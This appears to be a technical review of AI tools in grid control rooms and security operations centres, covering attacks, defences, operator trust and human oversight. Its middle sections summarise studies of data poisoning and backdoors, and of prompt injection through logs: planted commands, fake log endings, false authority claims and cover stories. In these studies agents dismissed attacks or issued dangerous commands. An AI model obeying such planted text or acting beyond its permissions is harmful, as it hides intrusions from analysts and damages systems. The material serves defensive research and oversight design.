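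A small change in a trained model's input can cause a large error in its output. In *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, Parker (2026) searched for such errors in a surrogate model that predicts AC power flow on a 14-bus grid. In 64 of 90 searches, Parker found conditions in which the surrogate predicted an acceptable voltage of at least 0.94 per unit when the true voltage was 0.90 or lower. Changing one or two inputs was usually enough.

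Parker's inputs were all within their permitted ranges and described conditions that could arise without an attacker. A conventional power-flow calculation with the same inputs would expose the error, but it would not detect false measurements because it would start from the same false data.

Attack detectors have a similar weakness. Hoque and colleagues' detector had an average F1 score of 0.88 to 0.96, depending on how they divided the data. Two kinds of deliberate alteration lowered the score to 0.67 and 0.34. These alterations would be impossible on a real grid, but an attack that obeyed the grid's equations revealed the same weakness in a 14-bus simulation.

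### Corrupted training data

An attacker who alters training data can make a model less accurate or plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor works normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, which makes it give the answer the attacker chose. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026) reports that such an attack on models that locate grid faults succeeded with 10 per cent of the training data altered. For a year of five-minute readings, this would mean altering about 10,500 records, so the attacker would probably need lasting access to the data store or its supplier.

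Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the test cases probably lack the trigger. If engineers take the test cases from the same corrupted store, the attacker's answers may even count as correct.

*Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (Agah, Li and Mohammadi, 2025) compared three designs of optimal power flow surrogate trained on corrupted data, including one that repairs its output. This kind of repair can enforce known limits, but the resulting plan may still be needlessly expensive.

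Outsiders can influence a SOC's training data more easily, because they generate some of the traffic. If an attacker triggers a type of alert many times with harmless activity, a triage model that learns from analysts' recent decisions could learn to close that type of alert.

### Logs as a way to influence language models

*The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (University of Illinois, 2026) explains that language models process developers' instructions and untrusted text in the same context, without reliably separating them. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text where a model will read it and be influenced by it. Security logs are an easy place to do this because they record attempted user names, web addresses and other text that attackers choose.

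Attack success rates vary widely with the model, the task and the text. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, about a fifth of them manipulated. Without special defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4 per cent of the time on average.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) found that the form of an attacker's text matters more than its presence. They tested GPT-4o mini, an older model, on artificial logs. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never got a malicious entry classified as harmless, but false claims to come from someone in authority did so for 68 per cent of malicious entries. Summarising was the most vulnerable task. Text that imitated the end of the log and a final verdict spoiled 96 per cent of summaries, mostly by getting the model to omit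 the attack or play it down. A monitor that checked only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

Newer models are also vulnerable to plausible cover stories. In the simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, planted instructions changed at most one verdict. An automated attacker that saw each verdict and tried again had more success with cover stories, such as a claim that the activity was authorised maintenance. Of the attack cases that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had not already closed by mistake, it closed 22 per cent after one attempt and 56 per cent within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17 per cent after one attempt, and that figure did not rise within four.

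A cover story, like a false measurement that fits the grid's equations, agrees with the rest of the evidence. The story contains no commands, so a filter that searches for them will probably miss it.

Falsified data has more serious consequences when an agent can change the systems it investigates. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. An outsider with no special access could cause errors that left a false diagnosis and a harmful remedy in the system's records. The agents recommended or carried out that remedy in 90 per cent of 180 trials, whereas ten standard injected instructions all failed. The agents sometimes added accurate details about the system, which made the false diagnosis more convincing. The agents used GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, and those with GPT-4.1 resisted the attack somewhat better.

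Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, gave eight models cloud logs that contained planted commands, along with tools to run them. The models issued the planted command in 0 to 86.2 per cent of trials, depending on the model. The most susceptible model also issued dangerous commands in 44 per cent of trials with harmless logs, so some of these failures had little to do with deception. Recognising an attack was not enough to make a model safe. The model that never issued a planted command recognised the manipulation in 72 per cent of trials, but issued other dangerous commands in 19 per cent.

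Real systems may cut or garble the attacker's text before a model reads it. In one of Pasquini and colleagues' test applications, only web addresses reached the records, and their encoding distorted the text, but the attack still succeeded in 82 per cent of trials. In *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour tested which fields survive in a real company's systems and which agents they can influence.

### The dispute over realism

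Hoque and colleagues write that research in this area typically assumes the attacker has full, current knowledge of the grid's layout, and that this is the strongest assumption about an attacker. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that their attack is hard to carry out. The layout changes often because of maintenance and faults, and normally only control centres have it. Many meters are in protected substations, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong.

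Critics add that an intruder with so much access has easier options. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, intruders took over operators' workstations and opened breakers directly, without needing to deceive the state estimator.

Many early studies of learned models borrowed methods from image recognition, where an attacker only has to change the model's answer. According to *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), these methods often fail on grid data, because the altered data must also satisfy the grid's equations and preserve the physical effect the attacker wants. Even alterations that seem small may be unrealistic. *QSTAformer* (2025) tests a model of voltage stability with changes of 0.01 to 0.05 per unit, which it describes as within normal sensor error, but 0.05 per unit can be the whole margin between a normal voltage and its limit.

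An intruder with access to the breakers might still prefer to falsify measurements, because false data can conceal an attack. An open breaker raises an alarm immediately, and operators can often close it again. A hidden overload can last much longer.

Researchers have also reduced how much they assume an attacker knows. *HKD-ACPA* (2026) considers an attacker who has only local measurements and a detector's past outputs. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) points out that an attacker could alter public inputs to demand forecasts, such as weather data, without entering the utility's network. A forecast that relied on one weather service would be more exposed than one that compared several.

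The objection is therefore strong for coordinated false measurements, but it hardly applies to logs. The attacker Pandey and Bhujang describe has no password or access to the internal network, and only needs to send traffic to a public service. The evidence for all four kinds of attack comes mostly from simulations and test systems, so it shows that these attacks are possible but not how often they happen.

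### Defences and their residual risks

**Independent sensors** make it harder to falsify a consistent set of readings. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine government agencies, recommends training staff to check AI output against readings from other sensors, such as temperature or voltage.

Suppose line B in the small example has a second meter on a separate channel. This meter correctly reads 500 MW, while the other three show 400, 400 and 800. J rises to 60, well above the threshold of 9.2 for four meters, so the program detects bad data. A common procedure then removes the reading with the largest residual relative to its expected size. Here it removes the correct 500 MW reading, because the two false readings outweigh it, and J returns to 0. Operators therefore need to investigate such a conflict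 before the software discards any reading.

Attackers can also target independent sensors. *Unobservable False Data Injection Attacks against PMUs* (2018) examines when false data can escape detection in phasor measurement units, which are fast, precisely timed grid sensors. In a security operations centre, the equivalent of an independent sensor is a record that the attacker cannot edit, such as a list of approved maintenance. Analysts can use it to disprove the attacker's cover story, but only if colleagues keep it up to date.

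A digital signature lets the control room verify that a reading has not changed since the meter signed it. This protects readings in transit, but it does not help if an attacker tampers with the meter itself or steals its signing key. A signed log entry proves only that the server recorded the text, which may still be false.

**Separating instructions from evidence** reduces prompt injection but does not eliminate it. When Pandey and Bhujang labelled log fields as untrusted data, the average success rate of attacks fell from 26.6 to 17.3 per cent, and their strongest defence reduced it to 11.8 per cent. Karanjai and colleagues combined filtering, stricter instructions and checks on the output, and the success rate was still 8.4 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who made eight independent attempts would have about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

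In Shah's tests, Microsoft's commercial filter detected one of 32 planted texts and Google's detected none, although they recognised the same texts without the surrounding log. Pasquini and colleagues take a different approach. Before the agent reads the records, they remove text that users could have written. This blocked their attacks without making the agents less useful. Removing such text would be harder in a SOC, because the text of a malicious request is often the main evidence of an attack.

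Limiting an agent's permissions restricts the harm if falsified data deceives it. Shah recommends giving agents only the tools they need and requiring a person to approve changes. An agent that can only read logs cannot install harmful software, but it can still dismiss a real attack or mislead an analyst into installing the software.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* simulated a fixed policy that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let Gemini 4 dismiss others only when its stated confidence was at least 0.9. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's decision. The other 25 depended on its verdict, and it dismissed none of them. In three new simulations, it dismissed 4 of 23. The automated attacker failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted, but with so few cases, its true success rate could still be as high as 35 per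 cent.

**One-way data flow** protects the operational technology (OT) network from a compromised AI tool. CISA and its partners advise sending data out of the OT network to AI systems without giving those systems persistent access to it. An attacker who takes over the tool then has no direct route back to the breakers. But the data may already be false when they leave the network, and bad advice can still affect the grid if an operator follows it. Software updates and new settings also have to enter the OT network, and each route they take needs its own protection.

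## When operators trust a tool too much or too little

Bad advice does harm only if someone acts on it, and good advice helps only if someone follows it. A tool's value in service therefore depends partly on how people respond to it. Three terms help to describe that response:

- Trust is an attitude. Lee and See (2004) defined it as the belief that a technology will help a person reach their goals when a situation is uncertain and complex, according to Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*.
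- Trustworthiness is a property of the tool. It depends on how often the tool's advice is right, and in which conditions.
- Reliance is behaviour, namely acting on the advice.

An operator who distrusts a tool may still rely on it when there is no time to do anything else. Researchers can measure trust with questionnaires, but they need a record of what operators did to measure reliance.

An operator's trust in a tool is calibrated when it matches the tool's trustworthiness. Suppose a demand forecast is excellent on ordinary days and poor in heatwaves. An operator who trusts it equally every day may have the right level of trust on average, but will rely on it too much in a heatwave. Wenskovitch and colleagues use "misuse" to mean inappropriate reliance on a tool and "disuse" to mean rejecting a capable one. One cause of misuse is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output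 without checking it enough.

A high rate of agreement with a tool does not prove automation bias. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Its users agree with it 96.8 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of its positive predictions are correct. Automation bias could explain this, but careful users would also agree with the system most of the time if most of its assessments are correct low-risk ratings. A better measure is how often users agree with it when it is wrong. The researchers suspect that the interface encourages agreement, because users only confirm or modify the system's judgement and never enter their own.

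### A pair that does worse than the tool alone

Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations and 90 are correct. The operator corrects 5 of the 10 errors but also overrides 8 of the correct recommendations.

| | Operator follows the tool | Operator overrides the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | 82 good decisions | 8 bad decisions | 90 |
| Tool is wrong | 5 bad decisions | 5 good decisions | 10 |

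Together they make 82 + 5 = 87 good decisions, three fewer than the tool would have made alone. If the operator would have made 80 without the tool, a vendor could still truthfully say that the tool improved the operator's work.

Let a be the share of the tool's answers that are right, c the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and w the share of its right answers that the operator wrongly overrides. Then

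accuracy of the pair = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

The pair does better than the tool alone when

c / w > a / (1 − a)

More accurate tools are harder for an operator to improve on. For a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time, the right-hand side is 9, so an operator who corrects half of its errors must wrongly override fewer than 5 of every 90 right answers to improve on it. For a tool that is right 99 per cent of the time, the right-hand side is 99, and the same operator must wrongly override fewer than about one right answer in 200.

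This calculation treats all bad decisions as equally harmful. In the example, the operator prevents five errors but makes eight needless overrides. The operator's checks reduce total harm if following a wrong answer does more than 1.6 times as much harm as overriding a right one. This could easily be the case if the errors would overload a line and the overrides only mean running a more expensive power station for an hour.

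### ACAT and the engineer who preferred the manual

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed ACAT, a prototype that uses a neural network to recommend how to prevent the overloads or voltage problems that a contingency would cause. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues tested it in a replica control room with a simulated 118-bus grid (*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, 2022). Their only participant was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities.

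After a day that included training, the participant solved seven scenarios both with and without ACAT, never seeing the same one twice in a day. The researchers recorded how long each solution took, how far it left equipment outside its limits and how much it changed the grid. They also monitored the participant's heart rate and asked about trust and workload after each trial. The table shows results from the first attempt in each condition. A lower change score is better, because starting generators and opening breakers costs money and carries risk.

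| Scenario (difficulty) | Seconds, without ACAT | Seconds, with ACAT | Change score, without ACAT | Change score, with ACAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage in the north (easy) | 591 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| High voltage in the west (easy) | 462 | 103 | 77 | 296 |
| Overloaded lines into the west (easy) | 417 | 630 | 568 | 491 |
| Overload in the south (medium) | 468 | 918 | 369 | 182 |
| Risk of voltage collapse, line lost (medium) | 605 | 721 | 448 | 592 |
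| Voltage collapse, transformer lost (medium) | 289 | 148 | 203 | 370 |
| Possible blackout (hard) | 560 | 746 | 565 | 876 |

The participant was slower with ACAT in four scenarios and faster in three, including one solved instantly from memory. The time differences were not statistically significant. With ACAT, the participant's solutions changed the grid more in four scenarios and less in three.

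The participant rated trust from 1 to 5. In five of the seven scenarios, the average rating was between 1.7 and 2.3 for ACAT and between 3.0 and 3.3 for the written procedures. Wenskovitch and colleagues cite the overload in the south as a case where ACAT helped but the participant still did not trust it. With ACAT, the participant's solution changed the grid half as much but took almost twice as long because of extra checks. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since the change score also fell, to 285, when the participant repeated the scenario without ACAT.

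Much of the distrust was justified. ACAT often recommended disconnecting customers, a last resort that the participant never needed. It did not suggest common remedies such as switching lines or starting idle power stations. It also identified places by bus number, while operators know substations by name. The participant said interpreting a recommendation took longer than solving the problem without it. Persuading operators to trust this version of ACAT would have been a mistake. The researchers concluded that making a tool more transparent may not be enough if its recommendations are poor.

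The participant was also sometimes too confident. In the scenario with the lost transformer, the participant found a complete solution in the simulator with ACAT available. When carrying it out, the participant left out one action, convinced it was unnecessary, and some limits remained violated.

The participant rated their workload similarly with and without ACAT, but heart-rate data suggested greater mental effort with ACAT in at least three of the six scenarios analysed. Because the study had only one participant and used an early prototype, it is more useful as a model for future trials than as evidence about operators in general.

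### How GridOptions offers alternatives

TenneT's GridOptions tool offers operators several plans for preventing overloads, rather than a single recommendation to accept or reject. It searches for plans that differ from one another and perform well on several objectives.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes how operators use the tool. They first open a table for the default plan, find the hours with overloads, and check which lines are affected and by how much. They then add alternative plans to the table and check the line loadings under each in the same way. Finally, a drawing of the substation shows which switches to operate.

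Suppose forecasts show that line B will be overloaded tomorrow evening. The alternatives might look like this:

| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Change connections at a substation | Brings B down to 640 MW at no fuel cost | Takes another line to 96 per cent of its limit |
| Move 225 MW of generation | Brings B down to 650 MW and leaves the other lines well below their limits | Costs the most |
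| Postpone maintenance on a parallel line | Brings B down to 600 MW at little cost | Delays the work until spring |

Viebahn and colleagues argue that giving operators evidence for and against each option makes better use of their expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. For example, an operator who knows that a substation breaker has been sticking can choose a different option without rejecting the tool. But all the options depend on the same forecasts and grid model, so an error in either can affect all of them. An operator in a hurry may also choose the first option in the list.

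In the evaluation, all eight of the tool's users, all senior operators, answered a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four completed every task unaided, four needed some help, and none failed. The average trust score was 69 out of 100, which the researchers call moderate. The operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on AI, but were positive about its potential. The evaluation did not test whether the design improves how operators rely on the tool.

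Three of the eight also used the tool freely while the researchers recorded them. They rated its usability at 92 out of 100 and its workload at zero. The researchers had chosen two of the three for their excellent results in the earlier tasks, so these ratings are probably more favourable than the whole group's would have been. The three worked through the tool's screens almost exactly as its designers expected, although they sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew which switches to operate.

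The results show that operators can use GridOptions and are fairly willing to do so, but not whether they would notice a bad plan, because none of the tasks included poor advice from the tool. Viebahn and colleagues suggest testing this next, and note that a more stressful situation might also change the results.

*Operator Perspectives and Attitudes to Evolving Tasks and Tools in Power Grid Operations* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators. The operators regarded automation as essential because a more volatile grid takes more work to balance, but they were concerned about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Some hesitated to adopt new tools, partly because they had previously dealt with too many tools and with outdated systems. An operator with such experience may ignore a good new tool, but the survey recorded attitudes, so it cannot show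 how often that happens.

### From false alarms to missed attacks

Security practitioners have long complained about false alarms, but those who use language models now worry more about the attacks they might miss by relying on a model. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All had used language models. Seven were analysts, nine were security engineers, six were managers and three tested their organisations' defences by attacking them. In interviews averaging 79 minutes, the participants listed possible uses, sketched an ideal way of working and rated five risks.

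Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost every interview. Staff can review a false alarm and discard it, but a wrongly dismissed attack may continue unnoticed. Participants named several causes of over-reliance:

- Less experienced analysts are more likely to accept a model's suggestions.
- Time pressure and exhaustion make accepting an answer an attractive shortcut.
- A wrong answer can come with a coherent explanation.
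- People feel less responsible for a decision that they share with a machine.

Most participants wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. That would bring back some of the false alerts the models are supposed to remove, and the resulting alert fatigue. Some participants said that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, although others expected the models to help junior staff most.

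These are opinions, and the researchers may have influenced them by including over-reliance in the list of risks. Participants' practice also seemed to differ from their intentions. A few admitted that they do not always check a model's answers, and Thurner and colleagues warn that others may have overstated how carefully they check. Almost all participants suggested having the model retrieve relevant documents before it answers, to guard against errors, but only one reported doing this.

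Singh and colleagues (2025) analysed records of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in one SOC put to language models over ten months, or about seven queries per analyst per month. According to *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), the analysts mainly wanted help interpreting technical records and improving their writing, and they made the decisions themselves. Thurner and colleagues add that 31 per cent of the queries were about understanding commands.

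Analysts can make every decision themselves and still rely heavily on a model. Suppose an analyst asks what a suspicious command does, and the model says that it lists files but omits that it also sends them to an outside server. The analyst then closes the alert because of the model's mistake. The queries show what analysts asked, but not whether they checked the answers.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* also describes a study of incident summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often omitted critical details or contained errors. Those that analysts and the model wrote together took analysts less effort and were more readable and consistent. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) notes that most evaluations of language models for SOCs measure the system's performance rather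 than its effect on analysts' decisions.

### Experiments in a simulated chemical plant

The nearest controlled evidence on control rooms comes from a simulated formaldehyde plant. Like grid operators, the participants watched screens, received alarms and had a few minutes to prevent damage. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the Unexpected*, divided 92 people into four equal groups. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. The first group had unsorted alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms ranked by priority, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had an AI assistant that warned of faults and recommended steps.

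Each person handled three faults, and the researchers analysed data from 87 participants. The table compares the group that had the AI assistant with the group that had everything except the assistant.

| Scenario | Statistically significant differences with the AI assistant |
|---|---|
| Failed pressure control | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, fewer procedures opened |
| Failed nitrogen supply | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, more accurate settings, less serious consequences |
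| Failed temperature control with an alarm flood | More alarms acknowledged |

The assistant helped most in the two simpler scenarios. Part of the gain may have come from getting information earlier, because the assistant could identify a fault before the first alarm. In the alarm flood, it had no statistically significant effect on errors or consequences, though with only 21 people in each of the two groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. People made fewer errors in the flood when alarms were ranked by priority than when they were unsorted, but this was one of 31 comparisons between those two groups and could be due to chance.

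Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) also watched how people used the assistant, and report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the assistant only when they had too little time to follow a procedure, and so had the least time to check its advice. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the assistant. Some did not notice its suggestions immediately, and some skipped essential steps.

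In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 47 people who used the same simulator with or without the assistant. Those with the assistant reported a lower workload and better awareness of the situation. Among them, larger departures from its suggested settings were associated with worse outcomes. Because the researchers treated its suggestions as the best possible actions, the analysis can show the harm from ignoring good advice but not whether people would have followed bad advice.

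### How people and AI perform together

Experiments in many other fields have compared people, AI and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences in performance in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers describe a review they built that AI agents update automatically. The review's October 2026 version covers 420 papers on generative AI and has almost no overlap with the earlier experiments.

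| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both reviews, people performed better on average with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The operator who scored 87 with a 90 per cent accurate tool fits this pattern.

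The 2024 review found that the result depended strongly on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (+0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI (−0.54). One experiment used an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on two different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
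| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

To improve on an AI with this accuracy, people must correct a share of its errors more than 2.7 times as large as the share of its right answers that they wrongly override. They did so with birds but not with hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI. If so, decision support should work best for experienced operators in familiar situations, and worst in the unusual ones where they most need help.

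The evidence is mixed. The loss in the 2024 review came mainly from tasks where people chose among fixed options, as an operator choosing a remedy often does. *Confirmation Bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss reappeared in the 2026 review, but only 171 of its 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents selected that review's papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

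Where a control room cannot let software act without approval, it is more useful to compare people using the tool with people working alone, and people do better with the tool. Comparing them with the tool alone matters where full automation is a real option, as it may be when a security operations centre closes routine alerts.

### Whether explanations calibrate trust

Designers often expect that people who can see a tool's reasons will accept its good advice and reject the bad. The 2024 review found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly affected performance. In the 2026 review, gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations.

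The newer result does not show that explanations calibrate trust. Suppose explanations persuade the operator in the earlier example to follow all 100 recommendations. The score rises from 87 to 90, but the operator now accepts all ten errors instead of five. If conditions change and the tool is right only 60 per cent of the time, an operator who still follows every recommendation will score 60. Vaccaro and colleagues also call this part of their analysis exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways.

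To test calibration, an experiment has to include wrong advice and measure separately how often people accept right and wrong recommendations. A useful explanation would lead people to accept more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones. Thurner and colleagues propose such an experiment for SOCs, in which senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without the model's reasoning, sources and stated confidence. The practitioners they interviewed disagreed about the likely result. Many wanted reasons and sources so that they could check an answer, but others pointed out that sources are sometimes unreliable and that a model can give sound reasoning for a wrong answer, which could make people trust it more.

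Showing people the evidence behind a recommendation may work better than showing them the tool's explanation of its reasoning. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* reports an experiment in which participants made a high-stakes decision with the help of a recommender system. The researchers varied the system's reliability and how much of the information behind its recommendations participants could see. When participants could see this information, they performed better, their trust better matched the system's reliability, and they could tell when to follow the system and over-relied on it less.

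A grid tool could show the line flows before and after a proposed action, as GridOptions does, whereas ACAT displayed its recommendations as text. A SOC tool could show the original log entries beside each statement it makes. In both cases, the user needs enough time and knowledge to use the evidence.

### Why experience teaches operators more than analysts

People also adjust their trust as they see how often a tool is right. A grid operator can check a recommendation with a power-flow calculation, then watch whether the measured flow falls as predicted. If the tool is right 90 per cent of the time, an operator who checks twenty recommendations would find about two errors and could start to learn which situations cause them.

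An analyst learns much less about the reliability of a tool that dismisses alerts. Suppose one alert in 1,000 comes from an attack, and one tool misses 3 per cent of attack alerts while another misses 40 per cent. Over 10,000 alerts, the better tool would wrongly dismiss 0.3 attack alerts on average and the worse one 4, so both would seem almost perfect. Even those four errors would affect the analyst's trust only if someone discovered them.

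A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues how this can lead to over-reliance. People see that a model works well, skip one review because it is easier, then skip more, until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing the change. A SOC could give its analysts better feedback by adding staged attacks to the queue and telling them afterwards which ones the tool missed. With 50 staged attack alerts a year, the better tool would miss one or two and the worse one about 20.

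## Human oversight when there is little time

An operator may know exactly how far to trust a tool and still be unable to correct it before harm occurs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who usually has the authority to influence its operation or effects. They see its main aim as reducing risk, so a person's presence is useful only if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

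### Before, during and after an action

People can oversee a tool at three stages, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) calls design time, run time and inspection time. For a single action, these stages come before, during and after it.

| Stage | In a control room | In a security operations centre |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Engineers decide which remedies a tool may propose and test them in simulation | The team decides which accounts software may lock |
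| During | The operator accepts, changes or rejects a proposed shift of generation | An analyst approves or refuses a lock |
| After | Engineers rerun the case and correct the tool | Analysts check a sample of closed alerts |

The stages usually involve different people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a real-time layer, where someone can override a single output; a systemic layer, where developers look for patterns and retrain the model; and a compliance layer, where officers enforce regulations and contracts. An operator who sees a tool fail to account for a maintenance outage for the third time can't repair the tool, but can report the fault to someone able to fix it.

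Oversight after the event can prevent a repeat and undo some actions, such as a mistaken account lock, but it cannot undo a power cut that customers have already experienced.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold:

- **Power to change the outcome.** The person can do something that averts the harm.
- **Access to the relevant knowledge.** The person knows enough about the situation to see that action is needed and which action would work.
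- **Self-control.** The person can choose any available course and carry it out, which exhaustion or extreme boredom may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other interests.

The first three are also their conditions for moral responsibility. A company that holds an operator responsible for a blackout therefore has to show that the operator could have prevented it and knew enough to do so. Otherwise, Gaube and colleagues warn, the overseer may become a scapegoat for the designers' or the organisation's failure.

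The conditions come from a philosophical and legal analysis, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. One experiment offers limited support for linking the conditions to responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crash felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had a meaningful choice. The experiment measured how people felt about the crash, so it does not show that having a meaningful choice makes them better at preventing one.

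### "A person approves each action, so the system is safe"

This argument fails the test of power in two ways. First, approval covers only the actions that a tool proposes, so even flawless approval decisions do nothing about emergencies that the tool overlooks. Second, refusing an action can be dangerous. If the operator rejects the only remedy on the screen for line B, the line stays overloaded, so the power to refuse is of little use without another remedy. Sterz and colleagues call choices that make no real difference "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work.

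The argument also assumes that the approver knows enough. According to Gaube and colleagues, this requires that the information is available, that the person notices it, and that they interpret it correctly. In the case of the 02:40 login, approval would be equally uninformed if the file server's log were missing, if the analyst never opened the screen showing the record of copied files, or if the analyst mistook the copying for a routine backup.

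Self-control is hard to maintain when there is a lot to approve. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Grading involves no emergency, but the same can happen to an analyst who has to approve every lock at the end of a night shift.

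Overseers' intentions depend partly on what their employer rewards. A SOC that judges analysts by the number of alerts they close gives them a reason to approve quickly. Sterz and colleagues point out that even accountability can work against oversight. People who must write a report whenever they override a tool, and expect trouble justifying the decision, may let a doubtful output stand. An operator responsible both for keeping costs down and for overseeing a tool that recommends cheap plans has a similar conflict.

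All four conditions have to hold at once. If each held independently 95 per cent of the time, all four would hold only 81 per cent of the time. But they are not independent, because exhaustion, missing data and too few remedies can occur on the same night. Approval stops errors that a person can recognise and has the means and the will to prevent, provided it comes in time.

### The time condition

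An overseer can prevent harm during an event only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

The time to act runs from the first sign of trouble until the action takes effect. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as one factor that undermines the other conditions. A person with only a few seconds may not learn enough, and in extreme cases may not manage to press the button. Stating time as a separate condition shows which step uses up the time.

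ERCOT expects machine learning to help its operators make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments. Decisions will be faster only if a tool saves more time than operators spend checking its advice. A tool that cuts the time needed to understand a problem from five minutes to one, but whose advice takes three minutes to check, saves only one minute. To counter excessive deference to a tool, Sterz and colleagues suggest that people could form their own view of a case before seeing the tool's output. This also takes time, so it is easier when planning tomorrow's outages than when a line is overheating.

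### A slow overload

In the first example, the operator has fifteen minutes to relieve line B. Suppose the power stations can change their output by 20 MW a minute.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Notice the overload | 1 |
| Understand its cause from grouped alarms | 3 |
| Choose a remedy and run contingency analysis on it | 3 |
| Instruct the power stations | 1 |
| Move 100 MW of generation | 5 |
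| Total | 13 |

The operator meets the condition with two minutes to spare. If the alarms were not grouped and the operator spent ten minutes reading all sixty, the total would be twenty minutes and the remedy would come too late. Software that groups alarms well can therefore make human oversight possible without recommending anything.

An average of 13 minutes would not be reliable enough, because if the total time were normally distributed with a standard deviation of three minutes, the operator would be late about one time in four. The grid also stays exposed after the overload ends. Moving the full 225 MW, which also protects against the loss of line C, would not be finished until more than 19 minutes after line A tripped.

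### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power completely. The most authoritative account is from an expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators. The panel identified multiple causes, none of which was an AI tool. When it published its first report in October 2025, the chair of ENTSO-E's board said that nothing in the findings indicated a cyber-attack, according to The Sun.

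The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

| Time | Event | Seconds since the first event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada | 0 |
| 12:33:16 | Generators producing 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz | 19 |
| 12:33:17 | Generators producing 928 MW disconnect in five provinces | 20 |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe | 22 |
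| 12:33:21 | All AC lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect | 24 |

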